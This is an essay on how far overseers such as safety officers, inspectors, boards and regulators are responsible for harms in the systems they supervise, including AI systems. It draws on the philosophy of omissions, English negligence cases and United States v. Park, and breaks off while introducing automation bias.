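# The Responsibility of Overseers for Harms in the Systems They Supervise

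## What an overseer is, and what it means to be responsible

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to watch a system that others run, and to correct, stop or report what goes wrong in it. Examples include mine inspectors, bank examiners, company directors, and a doctor who audits the output of a hospital's diagnostic software. When such a system hurts someone, people first suspect those who ran it, but they tend to ask about the overseer next, such as why the inspector signed or why the board never asked questions. These questions have become pressing for artificial intelligence because lawmakers rely on human overseers as a safeguard (the European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems). They are hard to answer partly because the word "responsible" has several meanings.

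### The role

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish two layers of work around an AI system. In the task layer, the system and its users carry out a task. For example, software marks suspect regions on a head scan, and a radiologist decides whether the patient has a bleed. In the oversight layer, somebody watches that work for errors and steps in when necessary. The layers consist of roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who uses the software to reach a diagnosis is its operator, but she also acts as an overseer when she notices that it keeps missing small bleeds, overrides it and reports the pattern.

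A designer differs from an overseer mainly in when they act. The designer settles how a system will behave before it runs, and may have left long before it fails. The difference is smaller with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without needing approval at each one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that nobody can usefully approve dozens of small actions an hour, so the overseer has to do part of the work beforehand, by writing down what the agent may do and when it must hand a decision back.

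Bystanders are easier to distinguish from overseers. A passer-by who sees a driverless car mount the kerb may well have a duty to shout, but nobody gave him the job of watching it. According to Gaube and colleagues, an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them, so oversight never arises incidentally. An overseer therefore has a role duty, an obligation that comes with the position, in addition to the duties everyone owes to everyone else.

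Whether an overseer counts as part of the system depends partly on how the system is described. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. Managers can describe this as a machine plus an overseer, or as a single system with a human part. Manheim and Homewood also prefer a narrower definition of "oversight", which mostly detects failures or sets policy, while "control" prevents failures before or during operation. Gaube and colleagues count the power to intervene as part of oversight. Their wider usage is more convenient for questions of blame, since the central case is an overseer who could have stopped the system but didn't.

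### Five positions

Overseers of AI differ in how close they are to the system, and this affects what they can see, what they can stop and whom they can tell.

The overseer closest to a system is the person who watches it run. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a hospital, radiologists see individual scans next to the software's output, while clinical safety officers see dashboards that summarise its errors over time. A radiologist can override one result, but only the clinical lead can suspend the software for a whole class of patients, and the lead then informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor.

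A company safety reviewer works earlier, usually before release, and relies on documents. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The group cannot stop a launch by itself, because under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may approve or reject its recommendations. In May 2026, OpenAI still called that framework its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and moved the team's duties to other groups.

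Boards have more power than the advisory group, which can only give advice, but they have less direct knowledge of the risks. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards. In 2024, Jay Peters reported for The Verge that the committee would have authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, and that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations. The committee therefore learns about the risks from the people it is supposed to check. It can take its concerns to the full board.

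An outside auditor or evaluator works for a different organisation from the developer. Suppose a developer hires a firm to red-team a model, which means attacking it before release to find out how it fails. The firm sees only what the developer gives it access to. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming as oversight, and note that finding a fault prevents no harm until someone with control over the system acts on it. The firm can withhold its approval, which matters if others are waiting for it. It reports its findings to the developer, and the contract usually determines whether it may tell anyone else.

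Among overseers, regulators often have the most power to stop a system and the least information about it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect, including driverless ones, but much about how driverless vehicles operate is known only to the companies. Robotaxi firms employ remote workers who advise a car when it meets a confusing situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number on duty at about 70 worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Ed Markey urged federal officials to investigate the practice and accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". His own inquiry found that the delay between car and remote worker varied from firm to firm, apparently because each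 firm decides for itself how much delay is dangerous. Every firm also claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but according to Senator Markey's office (2026), a federal accident investigation casts doubt on that claim. A regulator that learns such things can tell almost anyone, including courts and the public.

### Kinds of responsibility

An invented incident helps separate the things people mean by "responsible". A hospital uses software that sorts head scans to put patients who are probably bleeding at the front of the queue. Two safety officers, Holt and Reyes, take alternate weeks. Each morning the officer on duty has to compare a sample of the software's rankings with the radiologists' final reports, and suspend the software if they diverge. In the first week Holt never opens the sample. The software works perfectly and nobody is harmed. In the second week Reyes checks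 every morning. On Thursday afternoon a technician installs a routine, scheduled update from the vendor that makes the software rank faint bleeds too low. That night a patient waits six hours for someone to read his scan, and loses his speech. On Friday morning Reyes sees the discrepancy and switches the software off.

The update is causally responsible for the injury, and so is the technician who installed it. This kind of responsibility carries no blame. A faulty gasket is responsible for a breakdown in the same sense, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) require only that something be *a* cause, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The software meets this condition too. On their account, it is responsible only in this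 causal sense and for the tasks its engineers gave it, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and so cannot bear duties or blame.

Prospective responsibility is the duty to guard against a kind of harm before it happens. Drivers have this duty for collisions, and surgeons have it for injuries during surgery. Holt and Reyes each had it, in their own weeks, for harm from badly sorted scans, even though nothing happened in Holt's week.

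Reyes is answerable for the patient's injury. It happened on her watch, it was the kind of harm she had to guard against, and the family can fairly ask her to explain it. She has a good answer, since she carried out every check the hospital required. Baum and colleagues would call that a justification, a reply that denies any fault. If she had fainted on the stairs and missed a check, she would have an excuse instead, because the check should have happened but it would be unfair to blame her for missing it.

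Some philosophers would deny that Reyes has anything to answer for. David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgment, and holds that the person must have had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Reyes suspected nothing on Thursday night. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from their co-author Kiener, that someone in her position had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The reply is convincing for an officer who helped decide how often to check, but weaker for one who inherited the morning routine and had no say in it.

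Holt is blameworthy for skipping the checks, even though everything went well that week, but he is not to blame for the patient's injury, which had nothing to do with him.

Holt will not have to pay anyone compensation either, because Holt's breach harmed nobody. Liability means being legally bound to pay, or open to punishment. As Porter and colleagues summarise the law of negligence, a claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. The vendor, however, may have to pay even if no one there was careless, if the courts apply strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of fault) to the software.

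### Duff's principle and Thompson's criteria

The technician was closer to the injury than Reyes, but the family's questions about the software's safety go to Reyes. The reason, according to the legal philosopher R. A. Duff in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, is that what people must answer for after an event depends on what they had to guard against before it. In his example, parents can be convicted under English law when their child skips school, which makes sense only because they were already responsible for getting the child there. A neighbour who saw the child heading for the shops every morning would not face this charge.

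Duff holds that responsibility is always *to* somebody as well as *for* something. A gale can be responsible for a damaged roof in the sense of causing it, but it doesn't have to answer to anyone. Holt must answer to the hospital for his unopened samples, but the patient's family has no particular claim on him.

Baum and colleagues apply the principle to AI agents. They imagine a research leader whose software secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She did not foresee that message and could not have stopped it, since the point of delegating was to give up control of individual messages. They would ask instead whether her instructions protected what her position required her to protect, including confidentiality, and whether she inspected and revised those instructions as carefully as the risk warranted.

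If responsibility afterwards follows the duty beforehand, a company can reduce what its overseers answer for by narrowing their job descriptions, or load them with duties that no one could perform. Duff leaves room for this objection by distinguishing the responsibilities that existing practices ascribe from those that people can justly bear. The truancy law itself may ascribe more than parents can justly bear, since a parent who sent the child to school, and punished him for staying away, can still be convicted. Porter and colleagues offer some tests for whether a role duty is proper: it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties.

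Having a duty is not enough to make an overseer responsible for a particular outcome. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives two criteria: the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and the person did not act, or fail to act, in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson is writing about large organisations, where so many people contribute to a disaster that it is hard to identify anyone as responsible (the "problem of many hands"). He proposes appointing overseers as part of the solution.

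The causal criterion is usually applied with the but-for test, under which an act or omission is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Thompson loosens this test because officials often say that if they had not done it, someone else would have. If that excuse worked for one official, it would work for all of them, and no one would be responsible. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The test identifies who is among the causes, but not how important each one is. People judge that importance by what they had a right to expect. Thompson thinks an oil executive's failure can rank among the most important causes of a blowout if it was a dereliction of duty, even if he contributed less than the crew on the rig.

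Ignorance and compulsion, by contrast, come in degrees. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Compulsion is rarely literal. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were bad. Thompson writes that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on safety spending that matched the risk. Similarly, a safety reviewer who can only advise may be unable to stop a launch, but she can still write an honest recommendation.

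Reyes is not morally responsible by these criteria. Checking again on Thursday evening would have revealed the fault, so her omission passes the but-for test, but she did not know about the fault and was not negligent in not knowing. Moral responsibility in Thompson's sense is therefore closer to blameworthiness than to answerability.

He adds that a verdict can depend on how one describes the outcome. On a strict test, there may be no individual who caused the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, but it is easier to name people who failed to take the usual safety precautions. This choice of description is a large part of the dispute over overseers. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car, had been negligent. Porter and colleagues recount that she alone carried criminal liability, after pleading guilty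 to endangerment. Endangerment is the offence of exposing someone to danger, and a prosecutor can prove it even if no one died.

Suppose the update had arrived on the Monday of Holt's week and the patient on the Wednesday. Holt would have found the fault if he had looked at Tuesday's sample. He leaves the file unopened, just as he did in the quiet week, but this time a man loses his speech. Is Holt responsible for that loss, or only for failing to supervise?

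## Omission: when failing to act is more than not helping

Holt can argue that he at most failed to help, since he neither installed the update nor touched the patient. Many philosophers would grant him that letting harm happen is less grave than doing it. Nobody would blame a hospital visitor who walked past the unopened file that Tuesday for the man's lost speech. Holt's defence is weaker where it assumes that an overseer who fails to act is in the same position as that visitor.

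### Doing and allowing harm

Someone who holds a man's head under water does harm, while someone who has a rope but only watches him drown allows it. The distinction between doing and allowing harm is not quite the same as the distinction between action and inaction. Philippa Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance himself, though by inaction. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* takes from Jonathan Bennett, a benefactor acts, phoning her attorney to cancel a payment, but she only allows a starving child to die.

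Foot looks instead at how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by removing a barrier to it or not stepping in to stop it. By this test, Holt allowed the injury, because the sequence began with the update.

Foot thinks allowing harm is usually easier to justify than doing it, because rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to aid. Warren Quinn's reason is that if other people could injure me whenever they stood to gain more than I would lose, my body would belong to the community, not to me. Fiona Woollard adds that my body and belongings would hardly be mine if others could call on them whenever their need was greater. She therefore defends both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

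Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, deny that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. James Rachels gave the best-known argument for this conclusion. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones is as bad as Smith. He concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that other factors must explain why typical killings seem worse. Bennett suggests one such factor is that it usually takes little effort to avoid killing people and a great deal to save them.

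Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan objects to this inference because a factor can matter in one setting and make no difference in another.

Quinn's reply is the most useful for judging overseers. He holds that doing harm requires more justification than allowing it, but this doesn't settle how bad either is when it is unjustified. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but when they break in without any, it is at least as bad as when a citizen does. Holt has no justification for leaving the file unopened, so he has no defense even if Quinn is right about doing and allowing.

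### The argument from the role

Woollard's permission to allow harm protects people's control over their own lives. A visitor with a duty to check every hospital's software would have time for nothing else. Holt gave up some of that freedom when he took the job. The argument against him runs as follows:

1. His role carries a duty to guard against this kind of harm.
2. Other people rely on him to perform that duty.
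3. He did not perform it.
4. Therefore he cannot excuse his failure as merely not helping.

The duty in the first premise has to cover the harm in question. Holt's morning check was meant to protect patients from badly sorted scans, so if a thief had copied the scans that week, Holt's laziness would have breached no duty about theft. It is harder to say whom he owed the duty to. An employee who breaks a workplace rule wrongs his employer, but he doesn't automatically wrong everyone the rule might have helped. Holt plausibly wronged the patient, because the hospital made this rule for patients' sake. English judges have refused to draw the same conclusion about the police.

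Reliance matters because it changes what other people do. Radiologists who know that someone compares the two lists every morning have less reason to keep their own tally of missed bleeds, and the hospital has no reason to hire a second checker. If Holt doesn't look, patients may be worse off than if his post had never existed, even if they have never heard of him. The radiologists' reliance makes his failure more serious, but his duty to open the file probably doesn't depend on it. He would still have had that duty if they had distrusted him and kept their own tally.

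The third premise is easy to misread, because people also say that an overseer "failed" when they mean only that harm occurred while she was supervising. Reyes carried out every check, so she did not fail to perform her duty, and the argument doesn't apply to her.

Holt could also reply that the man would have lost his speech even if Holt had never been born. Bennett thinks this kind of reply is confused. A person who doesn't exist exercises no agency, whereas Holt was there and could have prevented the harm, but didn't. The reply is probably also false, since without Holt the hospital would have given the job to someone else, who might have opened the file.

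The conclusion removes one excuse, but it doesn't show that Holt is as bad as someone who sabotages the software. It also doesn't show that he is responsible for the injury, which would require a connection between his omission and the injury.

### Omissions as causes

If a houseplant dies because its owner never watered it, the omission seems to be a cause. The but-for test supports this, since the plant would have lived if the owner had watered it. But it would also have lived if the neighbour or the postman had watered it. Likewise, the patient would have kept his speech if a nurse, or a retired radiologist living abroad, had somehow got hold of Tuesday's file and raised the alarm. The test counts all of these omissions as causes. *Absence and Abnormality* describes the resulting dilemma, in which it seems too permissive to let absences be causes and too restrictive to rule them out.

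The philosopher Sarah McGrath tries to solve this selection problem by saying that an omission causes an event only if the missing act would *normally* have prevented it. Owners normally water their plants, and postmen don't. In the hospital, the officer on duty would normally prevent a sorting fault because that is his job, so his omission is a cause and the retired radiologist's is not. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2017) also argues that norms solve the problem, and offers experimental evidence. Such experiments can show how people pick out a cause, but whether causation itself depends on norms is a separate question.

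Many people find that dependence hard to accept. Suppose the hospital had taken the morning check out of Holt's job description a month earlier. The scans would still have come in, the file would still have stayed closed and the man would still have lost his speech, but on this account Holt would no longer be a cause of it. The account also looks circular, because it uses Holt's responsibility to decide whether he is a cause, when causation was supposed to help decide whether he is responsible.

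McGrath's defenders have a partial answer. The norms need not be moral, since a flat battery can explain why a smoke alarm stayed silent even though batteries have no duties. The account is also less circular than it seems, because Holt's duty existed before the injury and the verdict on him comes after it. Double prevention, where an effect occurs because something removes what was preventing it, poses a separate difficulty. In some guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was restraining a spring. The absence of the catch helps to cause the shot, yet the gun is working normally. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that such mechanisms are counterexamples to two leading versions of the norm-based approach.

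It seems better to define causation broadly, much as Thompson does, and then use duty to select among the causes. The nurse, the retired radiologist and Holt are then all causally relevant, in the minimal sense that any of them could have made a difference, but only Holt had a duty to look. This view implies that a stranger abroad was also causally relevant to the injury, which sounds odd but doesn't mean the stranger is to blame.

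In *Omissions* (2014), Randolph Clarke declines to say whether omissions are causes. According to Nelkin and Rickless's review, he thinks that many omissions are simply absences, and that claims about their results are claims about what would have happened if the person had acted. The reviewers doubt that he can stay neutral, because an absence can hardly be a cause if causation is a relation between things. The dispute makes little practical difference to Holt, because on either view his omission is connected to the injury only if opening the file would have prevented it, which depends on what he had the power to do.

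### Deliberate and inadvertent omissions

Clarke's recurring example is a man who promises his wife that he will buy milk on the way home, gets distracted while driving, and forgets. He omits to buy the milk, whereas other drivers who pass the shop merely don't buy any. Clarke thinks the difference is that some norm, standard or ideal calls for the act, in this case the promise. For an overseer, the norm is the duty that comes with the role.

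Forgetting the milk is an inadvertent omission. Clarke calls deliberate omissions "refrainings". To refrain, a person must have a relevant intention that leads him to do something incompatible with the omitted act, but he needn't have decided against that act or intended not to do it. If Holt looks at the sample, thinks "not today" and goes for breakfast, his omission is clearly deliberate. If he decides to spend the morning on his annual report, knowing that this will leave no time for the check, his omission can still be deliberate on Clarke's account. If a colleague calls him away to a flooded storeroom and he forgets the check, his omission is inadvertent.

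People tend to blame Holt more in the version where he went to breakfast than in the one where he forgot. Clarke nevertheless thinks someone can be blameworthy for an inadvertent omission if his lack of awareness falls below a standard that applies to him. Nelkin and Rickless note that little is at stake in the milk example, and that this may affect people's intuitions about blame. When forgetting a check can leave a patient unable to speak, one can reasonably expect the officer to guard against forgetting, such as by setting an alarm. Whether his lapse is culpable ignorance depends on what he should have known.

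### The English rule against liability for omissions

English judges accept a version of Holt's defence. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), Lords Leggatt and Burrows explain that the law of negligence generally imposes a duty not to make matters worse, but not a duty to protect someone from harm. To decide whether defendants made matters worse, courts consider what would have happened if they had never begun the activity. Firefighters who switched off a working sprinkler system, and so let a fire destroy a building, were therefore liable. Firefighters who let a chapel burn because they had failed to find working hydrants were not, since the chapel would have burned without them too.

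Tofaris and Steel (2016), in *Negligence Liability for Omissions and the Police*, give a list of exceptions that the Supreme Court treats as a useful starting point. Someone who didn't create a danger has no duty to protect another person from it unless he has:

- assumed responsibility for protecting that person;
- done something that prevents someone else from protecting them;
- special control over the source of the danger; or
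- a status that creates an obligation to protect them.

Two police cases show how narrow these exceptions are. In the UK Supreme Court's *Michael and others v Chief Constable of South Wales Police and another* (2015), a woman rang the emergency number and said that her former partner had bitten her ear and was coming back to hit her. She also said that he would kill her, but the call handler, who worked for a neighbouring force, apparently didn't hear this. The handler's system graded the call as needing a response within about five minutes. The South Wales force, which wasn't told about the death threat, downgraded it to a response within an hour. About 15 minutes after her first call, she rang again and screamed. Officers arrived to find that the man had stabbed her to death. The justices rejected her family's negligence claim by five votes to two.

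The other case began early one morning in March 2014, when Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled into a ditch. He waved to warn passing drivers, then rang the police. The officers who came put out a "slow" sign, swept up the debris and requested a gritter without saying it was urgent. Then they picked up the sign and left. About twenty minutes later another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died. The court unanimously threw out the claim that Tindall's widow brought against the police.

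A person can assume responsibility by making an express or implied promise. In an earlier case, an ambulance service was liable because its call handlers had assured a woman with asthma that help was about to arrive. The handler in *Michael* promised only to pass the call on. In *Tindall*, the officers never communicated with Mr Tindall, so he could not have relied on them.

Leggatt and Burrows say that preventing others from helping makes matters worse, so it is not a true exception. They accepted that Kendall would have kept warning drivers if the police had never come, and that he naturally expected them to take over. The claim failed because the officers had no reason to know that he had been warning anyone; as far as they knew, he was an injured motorist. This principle could apply to some overseers, since an organisation that appoints a checker often drops its other precautions. A checker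 who knows this has happened because of his presence, and then doesn't check, seems more like the firefighters at the sprinklers than like a bystander.

The leading example of a duty based on control is a 1970 case in which young offenders escaped from prison officers on an island and damaged a yacht. The officers had custody of the boys, whereas the police in *Michael* had no control over the former partner. In *Tindall* nobody alleged that the police had even gone to look at the ice, and the widow's lawyers conceded that an unused power of control creates no duty. Neglecting the ice so completely therefore helped to defeat the claim based on control, which is an uncomfortable result.

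Status was the most ambitious ground for a duty to act. Tofaris and Steel argue that the police have a special position because they are the main body entitled to use force to protect people, and the public depends on them for that protection. They propose that the police should owe a duty to anyone they know, or should know, is at special risk. The majority in *Michael* held instead that the police owe their duty to keep the peace to the public at large, and in *Tindall* the judges considered the proposal incompatible with that decision.

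None of this cleared the officers of blame. Leggatt and Burrows call the officers' failure a serious dereliction of public duty, and a disciplinary tribunal had already found two of them guilty of misconduct and the third of gross misconduct. In *Michael* the court allowed a separate right-to-life claim to go to trial. The rule on omissions determines who must pay compensation for negligence, so it is a poor guide to who deserves blame.

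It would also give Holt's hospital little protection, because the relationship between a professional and a patient is a standard case of assumed responsibility. A public agency that supervises AI companies looks more like the police. If the agency failed to stop a dangerous product that it had done nothing to create, an injured user in England would have to show that one of the exceptions applied.

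### Whether public bodies should have this protection

The usual reasons for not holding bystanders liable apply poorly to public bodies. One is that a duty to rescue invades personal freedom. The other, which Lord Hoffmann called the "why pick on me?" argument, is that when many people could have helped, it is arbitrary to make one of them pay. Cornford (2019) observes in *The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities for Omissions* that public authorities have no personal autonomy to protect, and that if an authority exists to give exactly this kind of help, there is a good reason to single it out.

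Donal Nolan and Hannah Wilberg nevertheless argue that the omissions rule applies to private and public defendants alike, and Nolan regards the line between acts and omissions as fundamental for both. The *Michael* majority also saw no reason why taxpayers, who already fund the protective service, should compensate victims for harm that a third party did. They thought that nobody could draw sensible limits around such a duty.

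Cornford thinks both sides should start by asking whether an authority's powers and duties under public law can give rise to a duty of care towards individuals. If so, an authority that neglects its assigned function can't excuse itself as a bystander could, and the omissions rule doesn't protect it. If not, the authority is in the same position as a private person.

The House of Lords came close to holding a public authority liable for failing to act in *Stovin v Wise* (1996). A car pulling out of a side road hit a motorcyclist at a junction where a mound of earth blocked the driver's view. The highway authority had planned to remove the mound but, apparently through inattention, had not done so. Lord Nicholls would have held it liable because no reasonable authority would have acted that way. The majority disagreed, and the House went further in *Gorringe* (2004), where Lord Scott denied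 that a duty of care can "grow parasitically" out of a statutory duty that Parliament did not intend to be owed to individuals.

Cornford's diagnosis seems right. A regulator that fails to act doesn't have a passer-by's moral excuse, because acting is its job. Whether taxpayers should compensate the victims of its failures is a separate question about public money and the meaning of statutes, and one can answer no and still blame the regulator just as much.

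### Greasley's case that omissions are not special

*How Omissions Aren't Special* (Greasley, 2023) argues that people are no more responsible for everything that follows from their acts than for everything they fail to prevent. Greasley therefore calls it an illusion that, as law students learn, people answer for harmful acts as a rule and for omissions only by exception. She compares two English heroin cases. Kennedy handed a man a filled syringe, the man injected himself and died, and the court held that Kennedy had not killed him. Evans supplied drugs to her sister, watched her die of an overdose and called for help too late, and the court upheld a manslaughter conviction. In both cases the judges used legal rules to decide which of the events connected with the defendant were the defendant's doing. Greasley therefore reserves the word "omission" for failures that defy some expectation,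 usually a duty.

She also answers Andrew Simester's argument that duties to act are especially burdensome because someone who must rescue a hiker can do nothing else in the meantime. That may be true of a stranger on a mountain. But for someone who chose to be an air traffic controller, a duty to warn pilots removes only the freedom to do that job badly. Many negligent omissions are like this. An anaesthetist who doesn't notice a disconnected oxygen pipe is practising medicine badly, and by the same reasoning Holt was supervising badly.

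Greasley admits that such cases don't settle whether acts and omissions are morally equal, because the omissions in them are so much like acts. She still thinks a stranger who drowns a child does something worse than one who lets the child drown. Her account does explain why appointing an overseer matters. On a packed beach, it may be unclear which of a hundred sunbathers should have swum out, and the case against each one weakens as their number grows, but the lifeguard can't use that excuse.

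Her argument fits Holt, who had a morning routine and neglected it, better than it fits an agency that has the power to inspect but has never done so. Critics can't accuse that agency of inspecting badly, so they would first have to show that it had a duty to inspect, and not just permission.

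## The power to intervene, and overseers who have it only on paper

If Holt had opened Tuesday's file, he would have found the fault and suspended the software. But suppose the suspend control had been broken since the spring, nobody had noticed, and he had no other way to stop the software in time. Holt would have been just as lazy, but it would no longer be clear that his laziness contributed to the patient's loss of speech.

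### Sloth and Shark

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza devised two cases that isolate this problem. In "Sloth", John is walking by the sea when he sees a drowning child. He thinks a rescue would be easy, but he can't be bothered and walks on. Unknown to him, the child was going to drown a second later whatever John did. In "Shark", the child has more time, but sharks that John can't see would have eaten John if he had jumped in. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) concludes that John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save him.

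Fischer's critics accept this verdict but disagree about the reason for it. Harry Frankfurt's counterexample challenges what would be the simplest reason, that nobody is responsible for omitting something he couldn't have done. In it there are no sharks, but John has a hidden compulsion that would have overwhelmed him if he had started to consider a rescue. In a popular variant, an observer monitors John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help. (Later papers often call this case "Sloth".) John never considers helping, so the observer never acts. He couldn't have saved the child, but he seems just as responsible as if there had been no observer.

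Fischer's solution is that responsibility requires "guidance control", which doesn't include the ability to do otherwise. He imagines a driver who steers her car to the right, not knowing that a fault would have sent it right whichever way she turned the wheel. She guides the car, even though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. For an omission like John's, guidance control requires that he acted from his own capacity to respond to reasons and that the outcome depended on how he moved. To test whether the outcome depended on his movements, Fischer ignores any new chain of events that would have started but didn't, such as the observer's intervention. Without that intervention, John would have saved the child by jumping in. In the shark case, jumping in would still have failed, because the sharks were already in the water.

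Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, accepts both verdicts but thinks the theory fails if the sharks are in a pen and a bad man is ready to open the gate if anyone attempts a rescue. Fischer and Ravizza treat his opening the gate as a new chain of events, so they ignore it and hold John responsible for not saving the child. Clarke replies that John isn't responsible, and that it makes no difference whether a man opens the gate or an excited shark breaks it. He suggests another condition: a person is responsible for omitting an act only if he would have been able to do it had he intended to. John meets this condition when there is only the observer, but not when there are sharks, penned or free.

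Swenson (2016) objects in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* that nothing similar seems to hold for actions. Suppose Jones votes for candidate A of his own accord, but a chip in his brain would have forced him to do so if he had decided to vote for B. Jones seems responsible for voting for A. By Clarke's condition, he isn't responsible for not voting for B, even though he knowingly did both by casting one vote. Swenson doubts that anyone has found a principled difference between the sharks, the penned sharks and the observer. He still accepts the verdict about the sharks and becomes more sceptical of the cases that seemed to show that someone can be responsible without having alternatives.

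Overseers rarely face anyone who can read their thoughts, so this dispute matters less to them than what the two sides agree on. If an overseer's attempt to stop the system would have failed, she is not responsible for failing to stop it. Holt, whose control was broken, is in the same position as John among the sharks. He is responsible for not opening the file, and perhaps for never testing the control, but not for failing to suspend the software. An overseer whose manager would only have pressed her to change her mind is in a different position, because she could have refused.

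### An inspection that might have worked

Real inspections are seldom certain to find a fault. Suppose Marsh, a lift inspector, has to examine a cable in March. The cable has a cracked strand, and the standard inspection finds such cracks 40% of the time. Marsh skips the inspection. In April the cable snaps and a passenger is badly hurt.

The accident would probably have happened even if Marsh had done his job. English courts usually ask whether the defendant's failure caused the harm on the balance of probabilities, meaning with a probability above 0.5. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury properly. The trial judge found that he had lost a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disability by then, and awarded him a quarter of the full damages for that disability. The House of Lords held that he should get nothing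 for it. On this approach Marsh would owe the passenger nothing, but he might owe her full compensation if the inspection had been slightly more than 50 per cent reliable.

This cut-off may be convenient for courts, but it is a poor guide to blame. Calling Marsh 40 per cent responsible for the injury would also be misleading, since it suggests that he caused two-fifths of it. He is wholly to blame for skipping the inspection and depriving the passenger of a 40 per cent chance of escaping harm. He is not to blame for the injury in the way he would be if the inspection had been certain to find the crack. But he is still answerable for it, because it is the kind of harm he had to guard against, and the fact that it would probably have happened anyway doesn't explain why he stayed at home.

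Marsh's excuse gets weaker if he skips more than one inspection. If each inspection has an independent 0.4 chance of finding the crack, the chance that at least one of *n* inspections would have found it is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.64 for two inspections and about 0.92 for five. This calculation fails if the crack is somewhere the method can never detect, because repeating the inspection wouldn't help. The excuse also gets weaker if Marsh skips one inspection on each of a hundred lifts with cracked cables. He could still give it to each passenger individually, but he would have found about forty of the cracks if he had inspected the lifts.

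Someone also chose an inspection that misses most cracks. If the lift's owner knew of an affordable test that finds nine in ten and refused to pay for it, a diligent inspector could do nothing about the difference. The owner would have to answer for it. (Marsh might say that any other inspector would have failed too, but that excuse concerns how to divide responsibility among many overseers.)

### *United States v. Park*

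One doctrine in American criminal law applies to people who have the power to prevent a violation and don't use it. John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a national food chain, when federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The Food and Drug Administration had already told him about unsanitary conditions there and in Philadelphia. Acme made improvements but didn't solve the problem. The government charged Acme and Park under the federal food and drug law. Acme pleaded guilty, while Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1975.

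Aagaard (2006) explains in *A Fresh Look at the Responsible Relation Doctrine* that the prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to prove that he intended or knew about the violation. (Whether an overseer has a duty to find out is a separate question.) The Court had taken the same approach in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), where the jury convicted a drug company's president but couldn't agree on whether to convict the company.

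Aagaard argues that these executives are liable for their own omissions and not, as people often assume, for their employees' offences. He relies on the ordinary principle that someone can commit a crime by failing to perform a duty of employment. If he is right, the doctrine covers only executives who had the power to act, because a person cannot omit something he could never have done.

The Court held that the law doesn't require what is objectively impossible, so a defendant may offer evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he does, the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had that power. The Court observed that even if no executive could fully control daily conditions in Acme's 874 shops, Park might still have been able to keep its 16 warehouses sanitary.

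Overseers who delegate a task can therefore still have the power to intervene. Park could have sent someone to check, replaced the people in charge or paid for repairs, and the trouble in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt that his arrangements were working. A warehouse manager who had asked headquarters for money to deal with the rats and been refused would have a much better claim to the defence.

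### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

An overseer of an automated system may have a working brake or stop button and still be unlikely to use it in time. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided 26 people during a simulated fire. All of them followed it instead of leaving by the marked exit they had come in through, although half had just seen the same robot navigate badly.

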